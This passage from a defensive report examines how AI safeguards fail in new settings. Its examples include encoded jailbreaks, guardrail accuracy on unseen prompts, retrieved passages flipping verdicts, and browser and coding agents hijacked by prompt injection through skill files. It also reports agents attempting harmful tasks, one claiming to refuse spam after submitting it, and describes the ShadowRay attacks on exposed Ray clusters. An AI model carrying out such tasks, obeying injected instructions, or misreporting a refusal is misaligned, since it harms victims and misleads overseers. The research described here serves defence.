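Wei and colleagues' clearest example was a harmful request disguised in a text encoding. Large models had learned the encoding from web pages, but the safety examples probably contained nothing so unnatural. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful prompts adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests, and tried the best attacks on another 317 prompts. Attacks built on the two principles succeeded on all 32 of the adapted prompts and on more than 96% of the prompts overall. The models are long out of date, but researchers still use the explanation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends it to combinations of attacks, on the hypothesis that techniques a model resists one at a time may work together.

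An encoded harmful request is a covariate shift, since the correct response is still a refusal. An ordinary classifier becomes less useful on unfamiliar data, but here the model fails to refuse while remaining able to do harm. A weaker model that could not read the encoding would be safer against this type of attack, because its answer would be useless. Wei and colleagues therefore doubt that larger models will solve the problem, and argue that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A small guardrail in front of a much larger model may not meet this standard, since the larger model may be able to interpret disguised requests that the guardrail cannot.

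The explanation that jailbreaks succeed where safety training lacked coverage is hard to test, because companies seldom publish their safety training data and outsiders can rarely check whether a given input was covered. After any successful jailbreak, someone can say that the training must have missed that case. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) maps the domains of language that each stage of training covers, to make this explanation more precise. Experiments that choose a new context first and then measure the safeguard are better evidence than explanations after the fact.

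### Ten guardrails on familiar and unseen prompts

New wording alone can weaken a safeguard. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten publicly available guardrails on 1,445 English prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public collections that developers may have used in training. The other 145 were new, and about half of them presented a harmful request as ordinary business or research. Young reports separate results for nine of the guardrails.

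| Guardrail | Accuracy, public prompts | Rank | Accuracy, new prompts | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 1 | 33.8% | 5 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 2 | 41.5% | 4 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 3 | 46.9% | 3 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 4 | 27.6% | 7 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 5 | 24.1% | 9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 6 | 51.0% | 1 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 7 | 29.7% | 6 |
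| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 8 | 49.7% | 2 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 9 | 24.8% | 8 |

Part of the drop in accuracy comes from the mix of prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guardrail that passed every message would score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, even though its ability to detect attacks would be the same.

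Young also reports the share of all harmful prompts that each guardrail caught, which allows a rough estimate of its detection rate on each set. Qwen3Guard-8B caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but only about a third of the harmful new ones, so its drop in accuracy reflects a real decline in detection. WildGuard-7B's detection rate also fell by about half. But LlamaGuard-3-8B caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the new ones, so its 26-point fall in accuracy comes almost entirely from the different mix of prompts.

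The new ranking is also a poor guide for buyers. The two leaders scored about 50%, roughly what random guessing would achieve, and across the whole test they failed to let through about a third of the harmless messages. A guardrail that flags many prompts does well on a set in which 93% of the prompts are harmful.

Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap between the two sets, but in 11% of its responses it stopped classifying and behaved like a chat assistant, in some cases writing the content it should have blocked. Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 14% of its responses. Young suspects that the developers fine-tuned these guardrails from chat models and that unusual prompts brought back the earlier behaviour.

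Across all the guardrails, 97% of verdicts on business-style requests and 77% on research-style requests were wrong. Error rates for the categories of one standard public benchmark ranged from 9% to 28%. Young attributes the difference to how the prompts are written, since public prompts state their harmful purpose openly while the new ones hide it behind a plausible reason. Some of the new prompts are ambiguous, though. One asks about protections against social engineering, as an honest security officer might. The annotators agreed closely on the labels, but a guardrail that receives only the one message has little information for judging intent.

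The new set is also small, with a margin of error of about 8 points, and it reflects the author's ideas about what would work. Young cannot tell whether the strongest guardrails had memorised public prompts or had learned a style of attack that the new prompts lacked. For an operator, either explanation means that a high score on a public benchmark may not carry over to new attacks.

### Added documents

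Many companies connect a language model to a collection of documents through *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, in which a search program finds passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. The question doesn't change, but the text that the safeguards process may now be several pages long and mostly ordinary prose. Developers usually do their safety training without such passages.

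*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured how retrieved passages affect five guardrails. Three were versions of Meta's Llama Guard, and two were OpenAI's open models GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, instructed to act as guardrails. The researchers collected 6,795 harmful requests from seven public benchmarks and used a standard search method to add five Wikipedia passages to each. Eight language models then produced 54,179 answers to these requests.

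Each guardrail judged every request with and without the passages, and every answer with and without the passages in the accompanying request. A robust guardrail should give the same verdict both times, because harmless background text does not make a harmful request acceptable. She and colleagues measured the *flip rate*:

flip rate = verdicts that change when the passages are added ÷ all verdicts

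Operators can compute the flip rate without labelling messages, so they can also use it in monitoring. But a flip can correct an error or cause one. The researchers knew which verdicts were right for input guardrails because the benchmarks contain only harmful requests. For output guardrails, they labelled 150 flips by hand, 30 for each guardrail.

| Results on harmful requests | Input guardrails | Output guardrails |
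|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across the five guardrails | 3–24% | 5–15% |
| Share of flips from right to wrong | 72% | 64% of the labelled sample |

Llama Guard 4 did worst as an input guardrail. It changed its verdict on 24% of the harmful requests, and about 90% of those changes were from catching the request to missing it. But as an output guardrail, it was the most stable of the three Llama Guards. GPT-oss-20B changed its verdict second-least often on requests and most often on answers. Test results for a guardrail in one position are therefore weak evidence of how it would perform in the other.

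A single passage caused most of the flips, and further passages added few, although for Llama Guard 4 the share of harmful flips rose from 55% with one passage to 95% with ten. In most output guardrails, random passages caused somewhat fewer flips than relevant ones, while the effect on input guardrails was mixed. A different search method lowered the flip rates, but a substantial number of flips remained.

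She and her colleagues repeated the test with 1,569 harmless requests that guardrails often block by mistake. The input guardrails changed about 14% of their verdicts, but this time only a third of the changes were for the worse. These results suggest that Wikipedia text pushes verdicts towards "safe", which corrects false alarms on harmless requests but makes guardrails miss harmful ones. As with the ageing Android detectors, a drop in complaints about false alarms could hide a loss of security.

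Two simple remedies helped little. Having GPT-oss-120B reason longer before its verdict cut its flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points on requests and 1.5 on answers. With the same setting, GPT-oss-20B ran out of tokens and gave no verdict in about 20% of cases. Telling the guardrails to ignore retrieved passages lowered the flip rate in several cases, but for four of the five input guardrails it raised the share of flips that went from right to wrong.

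A deployer can avoid some of the problem by giving the guardrail only the user's request and the model's answer. The guardrail then works under the conditions it was built for, but nothing screens the documents, where an attacker might have planted instructions. The main model also still reads the documents, and An and colleagues (cited by She and colleagues) found that retrieval often makes the model's own answers less safe even when the document collection is secure.

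The study covered five guardrails and one document collection, so other combinations may do better. It also involved no attacker. The passages came from an ordinary Wikipedia search, and someone who could influence which documents a system retrieves might cause more flips.

### Another language

Pretraining gives a model some ability in many languages, including those with very little online text (*low-resource* languages). Safety training examples cover fewer languages. A model may therefore understand a harmful request in a low-resource language well enough to answer it, but not have learned to refuse it, which is an example of the gap Wei and colleagues described.

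Young cites several studies that found weaker safeguards outside English, including one in which ChatGPT gave unsafe output about 81% of the time in low-resource languages. Young gives no matching rate for English, so that figure is hard to interpret. Another of the studies compared ten languages and found that models were safer in widely used languages when given plain harmful requests, but more vulnerable to deliberate jailbreaks. A model may also be more capable in a widely used language, so an attacker who gets past its safeguards there can expect better answers.

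Guardrails have the same difficulty. Ming and colleagues tested several on mixed Chinese and English traffic, and Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard, which focus on English, handled it poorly. Some of the traffic contained harmful requests rewritten in classical Chinese. The table gives F1 scores (defined in the previous section) on those requests and on a second set they built from a published attack of the same type.

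| Guardrail | Classical Chinese, customer traffic | Classical Chinese, published attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 93 | 61 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 59 | 71 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 40 | 16 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 16 | 8 |

Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was far ahead on the first set but behind Llama Guard on the second. Familiarity with Chinese helps but does not guarantee protection against a particular way of using the language.

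If the model can also use tools, language may matter at more than one stage. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) separates the effect of language on whether a model calls a tool from its effect on safety after the tool returns text.

### From chat to action

An *agent* is a language model with tools that let it act, such as a web browser, an email account or a programming environment. In chat, a harmful response is text, but an agent can send that text to a victim or do harm through a series of clicks that each look harmless. An agent's prompt also differs from a chat prompt because it contains descriptions of web pages and a record of earlier actions as well as the user's request.

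In an early study, *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models that refuse harmful requests in chat also refuse them when operating a browser. They assembled 100 harmful tasks, each with a chat version and a browser version. For example, the chat version might ask for a fraudulent email, and the browser version would ask the agent to write and send it. Most of the tasks ran on imitation websites to avoid harming anyone outside the experiment.

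GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, attempted 12% of a set of harmful tasks in chat and 74% as a browser agent, although the requests contained no jailbreak. The published version of the study, *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (2025), covers eight models. As browser agents, they attempted between 10% and 74% of the tasks when asked directly, and the totals rose to between 40% and 99% after people reworded the requests that the agents had refused. These figures count attempts, whether or not the agent would have caused the harm.

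Kumar and colleagues also tested whether long context or access to tools alone explained the weaker refusals. Putting a Wikipedia page of almost 25,000 tokens before the chat requests did not weaken refusals in most models, and giving the models dummy tools without the rest of the browser setting made little difference. The researchers concluded that the likely cause was a lack of safety training in agent settings as a whole. Agents sometimes wrote that they could not help and then carried on with the task.

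Other studies from the period found similar gaps. *Why are web AI agents more vulnerable than standalone LLMs?* examines the components of web agents to find the cause of their greater vulnerability. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), one web agent did not refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, while the same model used alone refused all of them. The survey also reports that putting a model inside a coding agent made jailbreaks succeed 1.6 times as often on average.

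Those results describe models from 2024 and 2025. Companies have since trained newer models to work as agents, but part of the problem remains. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reports that a model's safety in text does not carry over to its tool calls. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes an agent running on GPT-5.1 that wrote and submitted a spam review, then ended with a message refusing to submit spam. An output guardrail that read only the final message would have recorded a refusal.

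Newer models are much better at resisting a related threat, *prompt injection*, in which the user is honest but an attacker places instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on imitation websites, using hand-written versions of published attacks. None of 140 attacks succeeded on tasks with several steps. The resistance did not depend on protective instructions. In a small test, Sonnet 4.6 ignored the attacks even when its instructions told it to follow any notices on the page.

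The same two models did much worse in a coding setting, where the attacks were in *skill files*, documents that contain instructions for a coding agent on how to do a type of task. One method succeeded in all 40 attempts against Sonnet 4.6, and one result against GPT-5.4 was 79 successes in 100 attempts. Averaged over the attack methods, the success rates were 33% for Sonnet 4.6 and 67% for GPT-5.4. Saban concludes that developers have hardened their models mainly for the browser, where researchers have concentrated their attacks. Skill files may also be harder to defend against because an agent is supposed to follow them, while it can treat instructions on a web page as suspicious. Either way, the browser result doesn't show that the coding agent is secure.

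Even in the browser, where none of the 140 attempts succeeded, the true success rate could be as high as 2.6% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would still be useful to an attacker with many tries. Saban wrote the attacks by hand because the researchers behind several of the earlier studies had not released their computer-optimised wording, which may be much more effective. A small automated search also failed in 100 attempts, but it had only five tries at each combination of task and attack. The study tested injected instructions, so it does not show whether the same agents would refuse a harmful request from their own user.

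### Fine-tuning and compression

In the cases so far, the model stays the same while its surroundings or inputs change. A deployer can also change the model itself, typically by fine-tuning it on the company's own data, such as past answers to customers. This data may be harmless. Qi and colleagues state their finding in the title of a 2023 paper, *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* Research on agents still cites it, for example *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026).

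Fine-tuning can weaken refusals partly because it adjusts the same parameters that produce them, and the company's data contain few or no examples of refusing. If every example shows the model giving a direct answer, the training rewards direct answers and does not penalise the loss of refusals. Refusals may also be especially fragile because they depend heavily on the first few words of a response. Wei and colleagues point out that once a model has started to answer, its pretraining strongly favours continuing over abruptly switching to a refusal. Harmless fine-tuning can easily change how a model begins its responses. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, a later paper, likewise argues that safety training should shape more than the start of a response.

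Guardrails are vulnerable to the same kind of damage. Young cites a 2025 study in which fine-tuning weakened safety mechanisms when the new training data closely resembled the original safety training data. This is a problem for deployers, who might expect trouble mainly from data that look very different.

When Ming and colleagues added examples of political misinformation to a guardrail's training data, its F1 score on a published attack that disguises requests as formal logic fell from 78 to 71. Its score on a similar set from customer traffic rose from 57 to 63. Neither set was related to the new examples, and nobody could have predicted from the training data which score would rise and which would fall. A deployer who fine-tunes a model or guardrail therefore needs to repeat the security tests on the new version, including tests for threats unrelated to the fine-tuning.

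*Compression* reduces the memory or computation a model needs, for example by storing each parameter with fewer digits or removing some parameters. It involves no new data, but it slightly changes the model's calculations. Suppose that for a borderline request the original model gives a 52% probability to a word that begins a refusal and 48% to one that begins an answer. If the software always picks the more likely word, the model refuses. A small rounding error could reverse the order, and the model would then write a full answer. Such errors might barely change scores on a test of general ability, because most questions are less finely balanced, but an attacker can search for requests that are close to the threshold.

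Compression may not weaken every safeguard. In Young's test, the smaller models in two guardrail families were more accurate overall than the larger ones (62% against 55% for ShieldGemma, and 60% against 48% for LlamaGuard-3). This comparison does not test compression itself, but it is a reason to measure a smaller model's security instead of guessing from its size.

### A guardrail that its developer keeps updating

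If safeguards fail because their training did not cover a situation, developers can add that situation to the training. Sangfor, a Chinese security company, has done this in production since April 2026, using a system that Ming and colleagues built. The system monitors live traffic behind a 1.7-billion-parameter guardrail for failures involving new jailbreak techniques or kinds of harm the guardrail was not trained on.

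When staff confirm a new threat, they supply a description and at least 30 examples. Several language models then generate about 4,000 training messages, half harmful and half harmless. Many of the harmless messages closely resemble harmful ones, so that the guardrail cannot just learn to block a topic or style. The system runs the current guardrail on these messages and keeps all those that the guardrail misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, plus a smaller share of the easy ones. It then trains a new version on the data from all rounds so far and releases that version only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat without losing more than 5 points on any earlier threat.

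| New threat, in order of update | F1 before its update | F1 just after | F1 after all six updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 73 | 97 | 96 |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 25 | 99 | 99 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 70 | 99 | 99 |
| Help with gambling | 60 | 99 | 98 |
| Role play | 87 | 98 | 98 |
| Mathematical disguises | 69 | 97 | 97 |

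An update took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process, and needed only about two hours of human work. Scores on six general benchmarks stayed level or rose slightly. Over two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. Ming and colleagues also tested a rival guardrail that adapts when it detects unusual inputs. It never adapted to the two types of misinformation because their wording didn't look unusual.

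When tested on new threats, the original guardrail missed 57% of the harmful gambling requests. In the role-play set, it caught 97% of the harmful messages but also blocked 67% of the harmless ones. The F1 score for role play was still 84, which barely reflected how unusable the guardrail would have been for honest customers.

Ming and colleagues were testing their own guardrail. They chose the six threats from its failures and built most of the test sets from their customers' traffic. They also appear to have used the scores in the table to decide whether a version was ready for release, which would inflate those scores somewhat. Other companies' guardrails did badly on some of the sets, partly because they follow different rules about what counts as harmful. LlamaGuard-3-8B, for example, scored below 1 on territorial misinformation, which a guardrail built for another country may never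 have been meant to block.

Three more test sets, rebuilt from published jailbreaks, are a better check because they do not come from Sangfor's traffic. The guardrail scored between 71 and 82 on them before it was updated and between 92 and 97 afterwards. However, Qwen3Guard-0.6B, a guardrail about a third of the size, scored 98 on the role-play attack without any updates.

The system also starts each update only after a threat has reached customers or the company's staff have found it elsewhere. For a type of harm that nobody has yet named, at least 30 similar messages must accumulate before the system alerts a reviewer, and the 16 to 24 hours begin after that. The system handles single requests and exchanges, so it does not cover attacks spread over longer conversations. Ming and colleagues did not report a test in which attackers who knew about an update tried to get around it.

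The system failed to fix only one threat, an attack in a low-resource language. The models that write the training messages are weak in such languages, so they produced poor examples. After two failed rounds, the system handed the problem to Sangfor's staff.

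## Protections that the original environment supplied

Developers can often retrain a model or update a guardrail that fails in a new context, but retraining does not restore protections that came from the system's surroundings, such as the clerk in the bank branch. A system that loses them can become easy to attack even though its model and code are unchanged.

A closed network keeps strangers away from a system, so the software inside it can work without passwords. Known users risk something by misusing a tool, such as their job, while an anonymous user can open another account. Limits on attempts stop an attacker from trying variations until one works. A human reviewer can catch a mistake before anyone acts on it, if the mistake is visible and the reviewer has time to look. Restricting a model's access to data limits the damage from a successful attack, because a model cannot leak customer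 records that it cannot read.

Organisations often get these protections by accident. A hospital may run a model on its internal network because the patient records are there, and a bank branch's evening closing helps limit how many times a forger can try. Nobody chose these arrangements as security measures, so the documentation may not mention them, and an engineer who later moves the system has no obvious reason to replace them.

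### From a wrong answer to a harmful action

Suppose a company uses a language model to summarise an employee's email. An outsider sends a message instructing the model to repeat the contents of other messages. If the model complies, the employee sees a strange summary, but nothing leaves the company. Later the company allows the model to send replies. The model follows such instructions as often as before, but now its replies can disclose confidential messages to the outsider.

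*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) uses Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for this danger, which arises when an agent can read private data, processes content from untrusted sources and can communicate with the outside world. The attack needs all three, because the attacker must have data to steal, a way to instruct the model and a way to send the data out. A company may add these connections one at a time, with a different team approving each, so a reviewer who looks only at the newest connection can easily miss that it gives the agent all three.

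Willison's term covers data theft, but an agent that can pay invoices or delete files can do harm without leaking anything. For the document checker, the dangerous new connection is to the software that opens accounts. Suppose the model accepts 5% of forgeries and the clerk in the branch catches 80% of those, so that 1% of forgeries lead to an account. If the app opens an account as soon as the model accepts a document, 5% do, even though the model's error rate is the same.

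### Ray: a trusted network that users opened

Ray is open-source software that spreads large computing jobs, such as training an AI model, across a group of machines called a cluster. A developer sends Ray a program over the network, and Ray runs it on the cluster. For years Ray had no built-in *authentication*, meaning it did not check who sent the program. According to Ray's *Security* page, "security and isolation must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster". Whoever provides the machines has to keep them on a controlled, isolated network. The page warns that anyone who can reach certain Ray services can run any code on the cluster.

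In late 2023, security researchers reported five flaws in Ray. Each received a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, fixed four of them but not CVE-2023-48022, Ray's lack of authentication.

Attackers were soon using it. In March 2024, Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* described a campaign that Oligo named ShadowRay. The company found hundreds of compromised clusters, each made up of many machines, in fields including education, medicine and cryptocurrency. Most already contained cryptocurrency miners or programs that gave the attackers lasting remote access. The clusters also held database passwords, keys to other machines, and access tokens for companies' OpenAI, Hugging Face, Stripe and Slack accounts. An attacker could have stolen models or tampered with them during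 training. Oligo has weaker evidence of what the attackers took than of what they could reach, although records on some machines showed that they had copied password files.

The size and length of the campaign are uncertain. Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted only 315 affected hosts worldwide that same month (*Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022*, 2024). The two companies may have counted different things, since one reachable host can lead to a whole cluster. Oligo estimated that the machines were worth almost a billion dollars, but this is a rough figure from a company that sells protection against such attacks. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods and campaigns, dates the start to September 2023 in its *ShadowRay* entry. Oligo bases that date on one address that had been accepting connections since then, but the first miner it noticed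 dates from February 2024.

A different group used the same opening in 2025 to mine cryptocurrency, search for passwords and spread across clusters through Ray's own scheduling features, according to Oligo's *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025). The group stored its software on GitLab, a code-sharing site. GitLab removed the account on 5 November, but within days the attackers had moved to GitHub.

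By then more than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first report. Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed only that some of them were vulnerable or compromised. Others were *honeypots*, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Nobody has published a reliable count of the victims. Exposure clearly grew, but the growth rate is uncertain because the same report describes the increase as tenfold, which does not fit a starting point of a few thousand.

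### Was it a vulnerability or misuse?

Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argued that the missing authentication was not a vulnerability "or even a bug". Ray is designed to run code for anyone who can reach its control page, so the company placed the security boundary outside the cluster and told users to keep untrusted machines from reaching the cluster. Anyscale had considered adding authentication but feared that users would rely on it too much and neglect network security. It accepted that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add authentication later. After the first attacks, Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* (2024) described the affected clusters as misconfigured.

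Lumelsky and Elbaz partly support this view, writing that the attackers "just used Ray's features as designed". In its first report, Oligo praised Anyscale's response and told users that securing open-source software was their own job, but it also described why many of them had left Ray exposed. Industry experts Oligo consulted had not heard of the CVE, or of the Ray feature that accepts jobs over the network. Many published templates for setting up Ray made its control page listen on every network connection. According to Oligo, even Ray's official deployment guide for Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing servers, encouraged people to expose the page. A warning in the documentation is weak protection if instructions elsewhere in it lead users to ignore the warning.

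Because Anyscale objected, the CVE entry carried the tag "disputed", which leaves open who is right. Many automated scanners skip disputed entries, so security teams that relied on them received no warning. Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities (OSV) did not list the problem at first. Its current entry, *CVE-2023-48022*, gives the problem a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 and still marks it as disputed.

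Anyscale's argument accurately describes the software, which worked as documented. But it failed as a plan for keeping users safe, because it depended on every user supplying a protection that many did not know they needed. An assessor could reasonably call the attacks misuse when evaluating Ray alone, but should call an exposed cluster insecure regardless of the CVE entry.

The company has since moved towards its critics' position. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, called authentication "a missing layer" and announced that each cluster could now require a secret token. He described the feature as opt-out, but it was off by default in version 2.52.0. The day after that release, OSV's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) listed this default as a critical vulnerability in its own right. According to Ray's documentation, authentication is on by default for local clusters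 from version 2.59 and for all clusters from version 2.61. In version 2.59, however, one common way of starting a local cluster gives only a warning if no token exists. The documentation also repeats Anyscale's original concern, describing tokens as a supplement to a controlled network, not a replacement for one.

Another flaw, CVE-2025-62593, further weakened the original argument because it affected people who had kept Ray off the internet. A developer running Ray only on a laptop could lose control of the machine by visiting a malicious web page (Saglam, 2026, *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*). Ray had a check to stop web pages from sending it commands, but researchers found a way around it. Anyscale accepted this as a vulnerability and fixed it in November 2025. In August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit and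 gave federal agencies three days to deal with it.

The laptop's owner had followed the advice about untrusted networks. But the assumption that only trusted requests would come from inside the machine was wrong, because a browser routinely runs code from strangers. Saglam therefore recommends tokens on developers' machines as well as on company servers.

### Model servers and personal agents on the open internet

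Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine, is a similar case to Ray. According to *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), it installs with a single command and has no built-in authentication. This is convenient on a laptop that nobody else can reach. But people also run Ollama on rented cloud servers, and several large cloud companies offer instructions or ready-made packages for this. If the server accepts connections from the internet, a stranger can use the model, download new models to the machine, create altered ones or delete those that the owner relies on.

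*Silent Brothers*, a joint study by SentinelLABS and Censys, found 175,000 exposed Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning. About 23,000 of them, or 13%, accounted for most of the activity, so many of the others may have been online only briefly. A single day's count would probably have been much lower.

These servers also lack the guardrails and monitoring that commercial providers apply by default. A provider that notices a customer writing fraudulent emails can close the account, but an exposed home server may have no accounts to close and nobody monitoring its use.

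Nearly half of the hosts had *tool calling*, which lets a model request that other software run code or contact outside services. Another program has to carry out those requests, so this does not establish that half of the hosts could take such actions. Where such a program is connected, a stranger who reaches the model may also be able to use its tools. The survey counted exposed hosts but did not measure how many attackers had used them.

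Personal agents have followed a similar path, with more at stake because they hold their owners' passwords and messages. The developers of OpenClaw, an agent that people instruct through messaging apps, designed it to run on the user's own device. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports from late March 2026 of more than 500,000 copies reachable from the internet, over 15,000 of them vulnerable to known attacks that let an outsider run code. Some owners exposed their agents by misconfiguring them or moving them to the cloud, and others did so on purpose.

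The OpenClaw figures are less reliable than those for Ollama because *ASTELD* repeats other people's counts. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* cites a much smaller number, just over 900 by January 2026, but it counts only agents whose central control program accepted commands without authentication. Those agents were leaking their owners' past conversations and passwords for other services, which the software stored in plain text. Storing this data unencrypted, a modest risk on a private laptop, becomes a serious one on a public server.

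### How to list the protections a system depends on

*Deploying AI Systems Securely*, published in April 2024, shortly after the first ShadowRay report, advises organisations that run AI systems built by others. The US National Security Agency wrote it with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends that deployers identify the security boundaries of their IT environment and how the AI system fits within them, obtain a threat model from the system's main developer, and consider the environment's security needs when drawing up contracts. If programs can reach the system over a network, deployers should check their identity and permissions.

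That last measure would have stopped strangers from running code on exposed Ray clusters. But the advice about threat models and contracts works best for a deployer who can negotiate with a supplier. Someone who downloads Ray or Ollama for free has no such contract and may have to work out the threat model from the documentation.

A deployer can do this by drawing up a list before the system moves:

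1. Name each protection. The developer's documentation is the place to start, especially any statement about where the system should run and who should have access. The deployer then follows one request from an outsider to its final effect and notes everything other than the model that could stop an attack. This often turns up accidental protections, such as the branch's closing time.

2. Name who supplies it, both now and after the move. Ray's *Security* page assigns the controlled network to whoever provides the machines, and the choice of which programs to keep apart to the developers who use them. Some platforms take over part of this work. Red Hat, for example, automatically applies network isolation, authentication and access control to Ray clusters on its OpenShift AI 3.0 platform. If the deployer cannot name a person, team or supplier, it should assume that the protection will be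 missing.

3. Decide how to check that it is there. Trying to get past a protection is better evidence than reading a setting. After the first attacks, Anyscale released a tool that asks an outside server to try to connect to a Ray machine. Its results need care: unusual network rules can hide an opening from the tool, and an open connection may turn out to have a password behind it. The tool would also have found nothing wrong with the laptops in the browser attack, because those requests came from inside the machine.

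4. Write down what happens without it. The deployer follows the same request again with the protection removed. If the result is unacceptable, it has to keep the protection, replace it or leave the system where it is.

The resulting list resembles the environmental assumptions in a Common Criteria certificate, except that each item has a named supplier and a test. The deployer should update the list whenever the system gains a connection, a group of users or a new host. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* similarly includes access control and network boundaries in all four of its stages, from design to operation, because organisations must apply them differently in each. For example, a boundary that protects training data from theft during development may do nothing to protect the public interface that customers use later.

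For the document checker, the list might look like this:

| Protection in the branch | Who supplied it | How to check for it in the app | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed network | The bank's IT department | Send requests from outside the app, without logging in | Anyone can send images straight to the checker |
| Known users | The branch, whose own staff scanned the documents | Submit a stored image in place of a live photograph | Forgers control exactly what the model sees |
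| Limited attempts | Nobody deliberately; forgers had to come in person | Submit many versions of one test card from several accounts | Forgers can keep adjusting a card until it passes |
| Human reviewer | The clerk | Submit forgeries that the model accepts and count how many the reviewers stop | Every forgery that the model accepts opens an account |
| Restricted data | The IT department, which gave the checker one scan at a time | Log in as one test customer and try to open another's documents | One break-in can expose every stored passport |

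Human review is the easiest of these protections to replace in name only. The bank could hire people to check photographs from the app, and its records would show that human review is still in place. But the clerk could examine the card and see the customer in person, while the new reviewers may have only a blurred picture and a few seconds for each case. If the clerk caught four fifths of the forgeries that the model accepted and the new reviewers catch one fifth, the share of forgeries resulting in an account rises from 1% to 4%, close to the 5% the bank would have with no reviewers.

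## How to test security in environments the system was not built for

Listing the protections a system will lose shows where it may become weaker, but not by how much. To measure this, testers attack the system in the environment it was designed for and in the new one, and compare how often they succeed. The comparison is easy to get wrong because testers may reuse attacks that suit only the old environment or try harder in the new one.

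According to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because models can react to tiny changes in their inputs and depend on their training data in complicated ways. For the same reasons, one test result is weak evidence about conditions that the test did not include. Testers therefore have to choose a limited number of environments and be able to justify their choice.

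### Describing the old environment and the departures from it

The first step is to describe the designed environment specifically enough that someone could notice a departure from it. "Images of identity documents" would cover both the branch and the app, whereas "flat colour scans of 40 document types, from one model of scanner, submitted by clerks who have logged in" would cover only the branch. Some of this information may already be in *model cards* and *data cards*, short documents in which developers describe a model's intended uses, known weaknesses and data sources. The Department of Defense recommends them to test planners because they point to likely problems.

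Testers then list plausible departures from the designed environment. Some are planned, such as the bank's move to phones. Others come from foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the provider did not intend but could expect from ordinary behaviour. A clerk whose scanner is broken may photograph a passport and upload the photo. Another department may start using the checker on driving licences, which were not in its training data. Neither is an attack, but a forger who learns of either can exploit it.

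Khlaaf's proposal for AI operational design domains is a more systematic way to build the list. The assessor starts with one intended application and considers all the domain's categories in combination, even those that do not look risky. Each hazard gets its own entry, with a field for every category. In one of her examples, a skin-cancer classifier misses a cancer in a patient whose skin colour was poorly represented in the training data. The entry records the application, the user, the patient's race and the training data together, so the assessor can see that the danger comes from their combination.

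For the document checker, combining "foreign script", "public app" and "customer accounts" raises the question of whether a forger would pick an unfamiliar type of document because the checker is weaker on it. That question might never have come up with a clerk-based system.

Khlaaf also rates each hazard by severity and likelihood, and repeats the rating after each repair. She acknowledges that estimating the likelihood of AI failures is an unsolved problem. Likelihood is even less useful for security, since an attacker can deliberately create a rare condition such as glare. Testers can use her categories to find environments to test, but they should not dismiss a condition because honest customers rarely encounter it.

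### One change at a time, then several together

Changing one condition at a time shows which change weakened the system and so what to repair. Testers should try each condition at several strengths because, as the experiments with noisy digits showed, a system can work well at one level and fail badly at the next. A sensible upper limit for glare is the point at which the bank would reject even an honest customer's picture as unreadable.

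Some weaknesses appear only when certain conditions are combined. A test that gave an agent the three parts of the lethal trifecta one at a time would find no leak. But the number of combinations grows quickly. If seven conditions have three settings each, testing all 2,187 combinations with 100 attacks each would take 218,700 attempts.

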